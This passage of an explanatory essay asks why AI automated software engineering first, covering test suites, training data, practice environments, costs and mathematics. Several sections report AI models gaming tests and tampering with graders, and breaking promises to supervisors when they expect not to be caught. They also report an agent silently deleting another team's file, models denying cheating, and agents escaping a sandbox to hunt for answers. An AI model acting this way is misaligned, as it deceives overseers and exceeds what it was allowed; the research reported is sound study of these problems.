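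Running tests takes more computing power and preparation than comparing text. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes test execution as a bottleneck in training agents and proposes predicting an agent's final score before it finishes the task. Some researchers have gone back to scoring code without running it, but they now use trained models instead of text comparison.

### When wrong answers pass

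A test suite is a proxy for what the user wants, and it can err by passing wrong answers (false positives) or failing right ones (false negatives).

Even a low rate of false positives does damage when right answers are scarce, so the same tests become less trustworthy as tasks get harder for the model. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts are right, and the tests pass all of those but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 right ones and 45 wrong ones pass. About 31% of the passing answers are therefore wrong, and training reinforces them as strongly as the right ones. The share would be only about 5% for a model that is right half the time, but about 83% for one that is right 1% of the time.

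The 5% is also unlikely to stay fixed. Reward hacking that passes the tests gets a positive advantage, so the model does it more often, and a fault in the tests that hardly mattered at the start of training can later dominate the results.

*The Verification Horizon* gives unusually detailed figures on reward hacking. The Qwen team reviewed a model's attempts at bug-fixing tasks after closing the obvious loopholes, for example by deleting later versions of the code that would reveal the answer. The model fitted its code to the tests it could see in 30% of attempts and tampered with the evaluation software in about 8%. Neither seemed to help, and attempts with tampering passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall, though the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it found hard. The model looked for the original solution in only about 4% of attempts, but this did seem to help, as 72%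 of those attempts passed.

The team then added a monitor that checks the log of each attempt and lowers the reward for suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix. The table shows average results on three bug-fixing benchmarks.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with a shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without a shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed in total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

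The model trained without the monitor had a higher total pass rate but solved far fewer problems honestly. These figures depend on the monitor, which was used both in training and to count honest passes, so any shortcut it failed to detect would count as an honest pass. The team tried to limit this by periodically reviewing new attempts and adding any new tricks to the monitor's list.

### Is checking really easier than doing?

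*The Verification Horizon* argues that for coding agents, producing a complex solution is now easier than verifying it reliably, which reverses the old assumption. A good verifier has to be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against a model that is learning to exploit it. Most existing verifiers meet two of these three requirements. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly robust, but they cover only a little of what the user cares about. AI judges can consider more of it, but models learn to exploit them. Human experts are faithful and hard to fool, but there are too few of them.

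Checking work is not always easier than producing it. An essay can take less time to write than to fact-check, and a scientist can propose a hypothesis in a minute that takes years to test. In programming, checking also has a theoretical limit. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended, for any nontrivial definition of "as intended".

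That theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because a training program doesn't have to settle every case. It can reject any answer it can't confirm, and the model then learns to write code that is easier to confirm. This works well for catching honest mistakes in simple programs, but much less well for catching faults that someone has hidden on purpose. A saboteur needs the program to misbehave on only one input, so the checker has to rule out misbehavior on every input, and a test suite tries only a sample.

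The objection also compares the effort of producing one answer with the effort of checking one, while training depends on the effort of checking thousands. A thorough test suite may be harder to write than the fix it tests, but once it exists, developers can run it on every attempt by every new model, so it can be worth writing anyway. Verifier's law and the Qwen team's argument are therefore compatible. Tests made it possible to train models on a large part of programming, and as models master that part, the remaining work is increasingly work that tests don't cover.

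Developers are trying to extend automatic checks into that remainder. For web pages, the Qwen team first had an AI judge score the code and some screenshots. The model learned to raise its scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that opens the page in a browser, clicks through it and scores what happens, and the inflation stopped. For everyday programming, the team used comments from its own company's engineers, who knew best what they had wanted. This feedback was faithful but sparse. After the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages gave no clear verdict, 20% were negative and only 3.5% were positive.

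Rewards for training AI to check other AI have had similar problems. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or report conclusions it hadn't established when trained with either of two rewards that scored each investigation separately. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, but the researchers also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms rare. Training without a test suite is possible, but it takes more work to design a reward that measures what it should.

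### Habits that training spreads by accident

Training on tests also changes behaviour that nobody scored. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) explains that training makes a trait more common if the trait appears more often in successful answers than in failed ones, whether or not it contributed to the success.

In the example with eight attempts, suppose that both passing attempts and two of the six failing ones agree with a suggestion by the user. Half of the attempts then have this trait. Now suppose that the update makes each passing attempt 30% more likely and each failing one 10% less likely. The share of answers with the trait rises from 50% to 55%, although no reward depended on it. In general, for a trait that can be read off the answer itself,

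change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, ω is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. Biologists know a more general form of this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average trait in a population.

To test the formula, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from another person, which could be right or wrong, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The formula closely tracked how much wrong hints swayed the model's answers throughout training. The model had half a billion weights, far fewer than any leading model. The formula is exact for models of any size, but developers can't use it to predict which traits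 will happen to go along with success.

### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

Success in training could easily come with attention to the grader, the automated process that gives out the rewards. Researchers call it reward-seeking when a model works out what will score well and acts on it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking. In a well-known case of hacking, an AI playing a boat-racing game went round in circles instead of finishing the race, because that earned a high score. It had no concept of a grader, so it wasn't seeking reward in this sense. In the opposite case, a model notices that it could rig a test, works out that a grader would probably catch it, and does the task properly. This model is seeking reward without hacking, and its good behaviour depends on expecting to be caught.

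That second case is hard to detect, because a model that aims to please its grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes in the style it associates with the grader, the model is following the grader rather than the other party.

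Researchers from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research applied this to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as the run went on. Its choices between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less, so the training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

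They found the same trend in a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

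The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw the documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed honesty would be rewarded. The apparently large improvement, to a 9% rate, lasted only as long as the model expected honesty to score well.

Models that had learned to cheat on tests showed more of this behaviour. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models with rewards they could earn by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, one shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

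The o3 result comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), the one attempt to repeat it on an open model, did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. It was a short course project, and Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model could simply mean that the invented documents needed more tuning. Still, it counts against the idea that training on verifiable rewards always produces reward-seeking.

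Variety in the training tasks may explain part of the difference between models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, uses a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across all tasks, such as seeking reward. A trick that works in only one kind of task is reinforced only there. If a developer spreads 1,000 updates evenly over 10 kinds of task, each trick gets about 100 chances to be reinforced. If the developer spreads them over 1,000 kinds, each trick gets about one chance, while the habit of working out what the grader wants could be reinforced by all 1,000 updates.

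*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. Even if a model is very unlikely to reason about rewards at the start, enough variety in training can make that reasoning dominant by the end. Nobody has yet tested this in a full-scale training run. If the prediction is right, developers face a dilemma, because they also use varied tasks to make models useful for a wide range of work.

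### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a file of about nine gigabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

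| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All of these are recent models from large developers, and the cheating rates of two from the same company differ almost eightfold. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable with current training methods, though we can't tell from the rates alone which differences in training explain the gap.

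Results have been worse on harder tests where models have more to gain from cheating. In July 2026, the UK AISI examined its cybersecurity tests for cheating, which it defined as going outside the permitted scope or doing something the rules prohibited. All five leading models cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute treats its figures as minimum estimates because the AI monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some cases. InternetUA reports that in the same month, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

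A low cheating rate is harder to interpret if the model is seeking reward, because such a model would also behave well in any test where it expected a grader to catch it cheating. Højmark and colleagues found that even in their own experiments, some models recognised that they were being tested when the prompt openly stated the preferences. One model explained that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

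## Plentiful code, cheap practice environments and developers who use their own tools

A test suite can score a model's work only if there is a program to repair and a computer where failed attempts do no harm. Programmers had made both for their own use long before anyone trained a language model on them, and had published much of their work. AI companies could therefore start training on software sooner and more cheaply than on most other work. Their staff could also judge the results, customers would pay for them, and the companies could use them in their own research.

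### A public record of how programmers work

Programmers usually keep a project in a repository, which stores its files and the history of changes to them. Microsoft's GitHub hosts hundreds of millions of repositories that anyone can read. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, from July 2026, is an open collection of this code. The full version contains more than 110 terabytes from 224 million repositories, in 770 programming languages.

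Much of that is repetitive or of little use for training. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, about 4.9 trillion tokens remained after Hugging Face removed near-copies, poor-quality files and personal information, compared with about 550 billion in the 2024 version. This ninefold increase overstates how much public code grew in two years, because the raw collection grew by only about two-thirds and a fault in the 2024 version had thrown away more files than intended.

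The Stack v3 has only the latest version of each project, so it doesn't show how programmers arrived at that code. GitHub also has records of that process. A user opens an issue to report a bug. A programmer proposes a fix in a pull request, which contains the changed code and usually an explanation. Colleagues comment on it before someone merges it into the project. *OctoLong* (2026), a paper on training models to handle long stretches of code, lists open training data that includes about 2.3 million samples of these reports and discussions.

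Few professions publish anything similar. In the essay *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, Griffith, an engineer with 35 years' experience, points out that medical records are private and that architecture firms don't publish their full design files. Law is a partial exception, since millions of court cases are public. But unlike a good pull request, a judgment doesn't come with a test that a computer can run to check a new argument. The Chinese developer MiniMax collects training tasks from GitHub partly because the description, the change and the tests are all in one place, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's account of its models.

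### How one repair becomes a practice task

Suppose that a booking program crashes when a customer picks 29 February. A user reports the crash, and a programmer corrects the date calculation and adds a test that enters that date. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, describe an automated process that would turn this repair into a practice task in roughly these steps:

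1. A program searches GitHub's public activity for merged pull requests that resolve an issue and add or change tests.
2. It splits the change in two, with the corrected calculation in one part and the new test in the other.
3. An AI agent works out how to install the project and run its tests. It saves the result as a container image, a package with everything the program needs to run in the same way on another computer.
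4. The system adds the new test to the old code and runs the whole test suite, then applies the repair and runs the suite again. At least one test, here the one for 29 February, must fail the first time and pass the second. The system repeats this three times and drops any task whose results vary.
5. Three AI judges read the user's report. The task stays only if all three find it clear enough to work from.

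The fourth step can still let a bad check through. In *SWE-Universe*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents write the checking script. Some scripts just searched the source code for the text of the repair. Such a script distinguishes the broken version from the repaired one without running the program, so a model could pass by including the expected text in code that still crashes. In a trial on 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a script that distinguished the two versions 85% of the time, or 78% once the researchers excluded scripts that took this shortcut. Their system checks for the shortcut while the agent is working and makes the agent try again if it finds one.

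Most changes never become tasks, as the table shows. The three teams started counting at different stages, so the percentages don't measure which method is better. *SWE-Next* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) kept only changes that made at least one test pass and broke none.

| Collection | Candidate changes | Finished tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Universe | 33.3 million pull requests | 807,693 | 2.4% |
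| SWE-rebench V2 | About 580,000, after a first filter | 32,079 | 5.5% |
| SWE-Next | 102,582 | 2,308 | 2.2% |

Chen and colleagues filtered out most of their candidate code changes before any agent began work. They discarded very large changes and those without tests, and preferred those with a linked issue, which left about a million. An agent then built a working environment for about three-quarters of these. Code that comes with a clear request and a test is scarce, and well-run projects supply most of it. Badertdinov and colleagues found that about 20% of repositories accounted for roughly 80% of the tasks.

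Developers can also create more practice tasks. One method is to break working programs so that their tests fail, then have the model repair them. Badertdinov and colleagues also released more than 120,000 extra tasks for which a model wrote the problem description from the pull request. Much of this material is free. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists seven open collections among the sources of the model's software tasks, along with tasks bought from vendors and tasks its developers built from repositories.

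### What the public record leaves out

Savenkov (2026) argues in *CIDR* that public code underrepresents the systems large companies run, which can have thousands of connected parts, decades of history and business rules that don't appear in hobby projects. His company, Fermatix AI, licenses a collection of 4,687 private repositories with more than a billion lines of code, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The gap is still real, because open collections exclude closed-source software by definition.

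The reasons behind decisions are harder to collect than private code. Savenkov points out that programmers' notes on their changes are often too short to explain much, and that discussions of what to build may be private. A programmer who tries two designs and publishes a third may leave no trace of the first two, and a system that collects merged pull requests captures only accepted work. Reinforcement learning partly makes up for this because the model produces many failures of its own. Those failures show what breaks a test, but they give little information about why an experienced engineer would have rejected a design that passes.

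There is now a market for this missing material. TechSpot reports that AI developers buy the messages, emails, documents and source code of failed startups to see how decisions unfold inside a company. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives*, citing Forbes, reports that some sellers have received as much as hundreds of thousands of dollars. These purchases suggest that AI can't learn the whole job from finished code alone.

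New public code is also becoming less useful as a record of human work, because AI now writes so much of it. Savenkov rejected repositories where AI tools had largely replaced human authors. The Stack v3's data ends in August 2025, when GitHub already contained a substantial amount of AI-written code.

### Practice on copies

Programmers invented containers so that a program would behave the same on a customer's computer as on their own. Containers also suit reinforcement learning, because a training system can start 64 identical copies of a project, let a model damage each in a different way, score the results and delete them all. Griffith contrasts this with plumbing in an old house, where the pipes behind the walls are unknown, and with medicine, where a doctor can't return a patient to an earlier state and try again.

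This practice needs little equipment. Liang and colleagues processed 102,582 candidate changes from 3,971 repositories in 30 hours, using 639 gigabytes of storage, no more than a large laptop drive holds. Chen and colleagues needed far more computing power for their 800,000 tasks, but they could rent a separate virtual machine for each job and store only one copy of the parts that many projects share.

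Practice environments for office work take more preparation than those for coding, because someone first has to build a replica of the software. For an early 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that sell practice environments. Their examples include replicas of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. A replica of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost, but it has to behave like the original. One researcher complained that many replicas were buggy websites of no use for training. A coding environment avoids this problem because the model practises on the actual program.

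But copying a program doesn't reproduce a programmer's job. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) describe what they think full automation would take. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells training environments and so gains if AI developers accept the argument. They expect developers to start by training a model on records of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward. The model would then practice in environments that capture much more of the job. They argue that if these environments were rich and varied enough, models would learn how to learn from their own successes and failures in real work, without a specially built grader.

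They thought the environments of the time fell far short of this, and compared training in them to learning software engineering without internet access, with a chat program without search, and with no more than two colleagues at once. Grading was the other obstacle. A good test suite can score a bug fix, but it's much harder to score whether an agent understood a customer who didn't know exactly what they wanted, wrote code that will be easy to maintain, or avoided a decision that will be hard to reverse. They concluded that software engineering could be "one of the first, yet also one of the last" office jobs to be fully automated.

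The weakest step in the argument is the claim that models generalise poorly because they lack good environments, not because of how they learn. Erdil and colleagues infer this from the history of pretraining, where more text produced broader abilities, and offer no experiment. Developers have since moved some way in the direction Erdil and colleagues recommended. A founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments increasingly include the project-tracking tools and code editors that engineers use. But a researcher at another company said that when many solutions pass the same tests, graders still struggle to tell which ones make better design trade-offs.

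### What practice costs

Most prices are private, so the figures below come from interviews and industry estimates. They cover late 2025 and early 2026.

| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One practice task | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain |
| A simple replica of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
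| A faithful replica of a product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A developer's contract with one supplier | Often six or seven figures a quarter | Barber and Denain |

A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. OpenAI bought hundreds of website replicas to train its ChatGPT Agent, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. At the usual price, they would have cost several million dollars.

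These sums look less remarkable beside the cost of computing. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, from August 2025, Erdil and colleagues estimated how much a developer would soon spend on computing for one task. They assumed that each attempt would use 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, so one attempt would cost $7.50. A group of 64 attempts would cost $480, and a developer who used the task in five training runs would spend $2,400.

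They argued that it makes little sense to save money on a task when a bad one wastes that much computing, and predicted that developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Prices in early 2026 were mostly below that, though the forecast still had some months to run. The $2,400 figure also depends heavily on the length of the attempts. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which Mechanize said was already typical in 2025, the same calculation gives $480. The retail price of tokens includes the seller's margin, so a developer would actually spend less.

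Estimates of total spending on environments vary. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected that to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Both figures could be right, since the first is a budget under discussion and the second is an estimate of signed contracts. Even the larger figure is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain project OpenAI will spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

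At these prices, a well-funded developer can also afford to build practice environments for other fields. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Software started with an advantage because its environments already existed, but that advantage shrinks as companies build them for other fields.

### Developers who use what they build

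A programmer at an AI company can write coding tasks, judge the answers, and notice the model's faults during ordinary work, without a customer survey or an outside expert.

By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by use of coding agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI also analyses this work to see where its agents fail. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed someone to step in at least once. Developers learn something from each correction that they would not learn from a test suite's pass or fail result.

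Anthropic has turned its staff's work into a test of research judgement. For *When AI builds itself*, the company picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher using Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The scores don't show that models have better judgement than researchers overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. The test requires detailed logs of experts at work and colleagues who understand them, so few companies outside software could have built it.

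Some direct testimony suggests that familiarity shapes what developers build. Barber and Denain list expertise in fields such as AI research among the reasons AI companies make environments themselves instead of buying them. One researcher told them that a very heavy user of Claude Code might be better than an AI researcher at finding the limits of current models. In remarks collected by Buteau, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an early passion for competitive programming. Holmes and Mann reported that Microsoft, Meta and xAI get training data from their own employees (*How Microsoft, Meta, xAI Get AI Training Data From Their Employees*).

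Most early collections of practice tasks used Python. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how easy Python projects are to set up, but most AI researchers also work in Python, so familiarity may have played a part.

For other professions, AI companies pay for the expertise they lack. Recruiters offer lawyers up to $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, if an exercise took a lawyer one eight-hour day to write and check, the fee alone would be $3,200, more than the usual price of a whole task. Mercor, which supplies such experts, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models. It pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* ("The AI 'data factory' behind OpenAI and Anthropic") (2026), which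 cites The Information.

So money can replace much of this familiarity, but not all of it. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A company of programmers can spot a carelessly written coding task itself, but it has to hire a second lawyer to spot a carelessly written legal task.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because AI developers also know a lot about meetings, hiring and office politics, and those have not been early successes for automation. Knowing the work didn't help programmers predict the order, either. Griffith had expected software development to be among the last fields to change, because a single typing error can stop a program from working. He now thinks he confused what is difficult for people with what is difficult for AI.

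### Customers who pay for code

Programming is expensive, and programmers can use a coding agent without changing much about how they work. Code, error messages and instructions are all text, so a language model can handle them directly, without the inaccurate mouse clicks that hold back agents on websites. The agent also works on the customer's own files, whereas a shopping agent depends on shops that may not want it. Barber and Denain report that Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping tool.

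In the spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimates that a coding task that takes a person an hour costs about $30 in wages, but $0.30 with an agent. The customer's actual saving depends on how much checking the work needs. If a programmer needs 15 minutes to review the result, the total rises to $7.80, about a quarter of the original cost. If the review takes 30 minutes and half of the attempts fail, the customer pays for two attempts and two reviews on average, which comes to $30.60, slightly more than having a person do the task. Automatic tests reject many bad attempts before a person spends time on them, so they make coding agents easier to sell as well as easier to train.

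Revenue growth fits this account. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, whose customers use it much more for coding, about tenfold. In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it 81-fold over a year. Todd thinks this pace is unlikely to last because there isn't enough computing power to serve that many customers.

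These totals cover whole companies and don't show how much customers paid for coding. Customers also pay for coding agents because the agents work, and the money then helps improve them. Demand explains why companies kept investing in software once models could do some of the work, but it is a weaker explanation for why models could do software work first, since lawyers and doctors are also well paid and their clients would also like cheaper service.

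### Software as a route to automated research

Besides customer demand, AI companies have another reason to care about code. Most of the work of building a model takes place in software, so an agent that programs well can help build its successor.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI publicly set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It says it has reached that goal, and it is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The automated researcher is meant to advance both deep learning and alignment under human supervision, so that each improvement helps with the next.

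Anthropic describes a similar direction more cautiously. It says it is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems", and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. It also says that it has not achieved an AI that designs its own successor, that such an AI is not inevitable, and that it could make losing control of AI more likely. Todd writes that both companies' stated aim is to automate AI research to bring about an "intelligence explosion", which is a stronger claim than either company makes in its own account. OpenAI writes that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue, and that it doesn't yet know how to reach the fully automated version safely.

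The companies' measurements may be better evidence of their priorities than their announcements. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on speeding up the code that trains a small AI model. OpenAI sorts its researchers' use of agents by phase of AI research, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. A company interested only in selling coding tools would have little need for either measurement.

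OpenAI gives safety as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, arguing that it could also be an automated alignment researcher and could help build defences against dangerous AI. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear the plan because alignment might not keep up with other progress. OpenAI also says it can't assume that alignment will keep up.

The dates limit how much this motive can explain. OpenAI trained o1, the model that began the current wave of reinforcement learning, on mathematics and coding problems in 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, both before OpenAI announced its research goals. The companies may have had the ambition privately for longer, but Barber and Denain give a simpler reason for training o1 on those problems, which is that their answers could be checked.

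## Which explanation carries the most weight

Software has automatic tests, plentiful data, knowledgeable developers, paying customers and tasks that AI can practice with few resources. Because it has all of these at once, software alone can't show which mattered most, but comparing it with kinds of work that have only some of them can help. The ratings in the table are rough judgements because these causes have no common scale.

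| Kind of work | Cheap, reliable check | Data | Cheap practice | Familiar to AI developers | Paying market | What AI does so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Yes, for much of it | Vast, public | Yes | Yes | Large | Writes much of the code |
| Mathematics | Yes | Large, public | Yes | Partly | Small | Settles famous open problems |
| Creative prose | No | Vast, public | Yes | Partly | Medium | Fluent drafts of disputed quality |
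| Law | No, verdicts are slow and disputed | Public court cases, private client work | Partly | No | Large | Parts of the work, under a lawyer's review |
| Running live systems | Partly | Little public | No | Yes | Large | Narrow, measurable parts |
| Customer service | Partly, since a closed case may hide an unhappy customer | Large, private | Partly | Partly | Large | Routine requests |
| Robotics | Often | Little | No | Partly | Large | Short tasks, and driving in some cities |

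Neither data nor a way to check results is enough alone. AI has gone furthest in software and mathematics, the only two fields where attempts are easy both to make and to check. A model can write a thousand stories as easily as a thousand functions, and it has read a vast number of both, but no program can reliably pick out the good stories. In robotics the check is often easy, since a cup is either in the dishwasher or it isn't, but a robot practises at the speed of the physical world and can break things.

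The last column is biased, though, because benchmarks, like training, need a way to score answers. Progress is therefore easiest to see where answers are easy to check. If AI had improved at fiction as fast as at programming, few tests would show it. This bias can't explain the whole gap, because models also did poorly at designing evaluations, where METR's staff judged the work themselves.

### Mathematics has a check but few customers

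Mathematics is the best test of whether demand determines the order of automation. It has one of the most reliable verifiers in any field, a program called Lean. A person or a model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the earlier ones.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, many of them with Lean proofs. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) singles out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, finding answers even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

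A month earlier, OpenAI's agents had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems by proving that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the Lean version of the proof at 17.4 million lines.

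Few customers were waiting for these results. Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that even for the fluid equations, which engineers use every day, practical applications may be years away, if they ever come. If customers' money decided the order of automation, the most dramatic gains should have come in law, medicine or office work, not in complexity theory.

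The same papers also allow a narrower comparison, between a proof's logic and its explanation. The model, the subject and the market were the same for both, but a computer can check only the logic. Aaronson quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for years. She found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply, and it scattered the claims about one key construction across the text. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians had a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof.

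AI models may explain their work poorly partly because developers have not made clarity a priority. In an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the OpenAI team whose model reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad said they had not tried hard to make its proofs readable. They could run a proof through ChatGPT to get a clearer version that was still correct.

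### How much of the credit belongs to Lean

That interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, also suggests that proof checkers don't fully explain AI's progress in mathematics. The team chose not to use Lean, a proof checker, because they wanted general reasoning skills. Their model instead wrote proofs in ordinary language, which they treated as a hard-to-verify task. OpenAI hired former Olympiad medallists to grade the final answers, three for each proof.

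Lean also came late in the Navier–Stokes work, when it was used to confirm a solution the agents had already found. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached their solution after about 88 hours, and that writing it in Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. Lean may still have played a part in the model's earlier training, which OpenAI has not described in detail.

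So a formal verifier isn't strictly necessary. Mathematics has an advantage even without one, because its claims are definite, contest problems have known answers, and trained readers usually agree on whether a step is wrong. But this kind of checking takes a lot of effort. When OpenAI tried ten research-level problems in February 2026, it noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review."

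Lean's clearest contribution is letting people trust results faster than experts can read them. Aaronson notes that several AI results have needed retractions, but none of those had Lean proofs. He also warns that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit the remaining bugs.

### Two other explanations for the mathematics

AI companies care about mathematics even if their customers don't. The slides for the OpenAI chief executive's 2021 pitch to Sequoia already included Olympiad gold. By 2026 the companies were racing each other. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within a day of each other (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Mathematics is therefore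 evidence against customer demand as the main cause, but not against the developers' own interest.

The second complication is that progress in code may have carried over to mathematics. Many of the advances in mathematics came from general-purpose models with no special mathematical training, according to a feature in Nature. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared existing open models before and after reinforcement learning. Models trained only on code improved by 9.5 percentage points on coding tests and by 15.4 points on mathematics. If mathematics improved partly because of code, the two fields are not independent cases, which would weaken the comparison between them. But it wouldn't favour demand or familiarity over verifiers as the explanation, because the training on code also relied on automatic checks.

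### Familiar work with poor feedback

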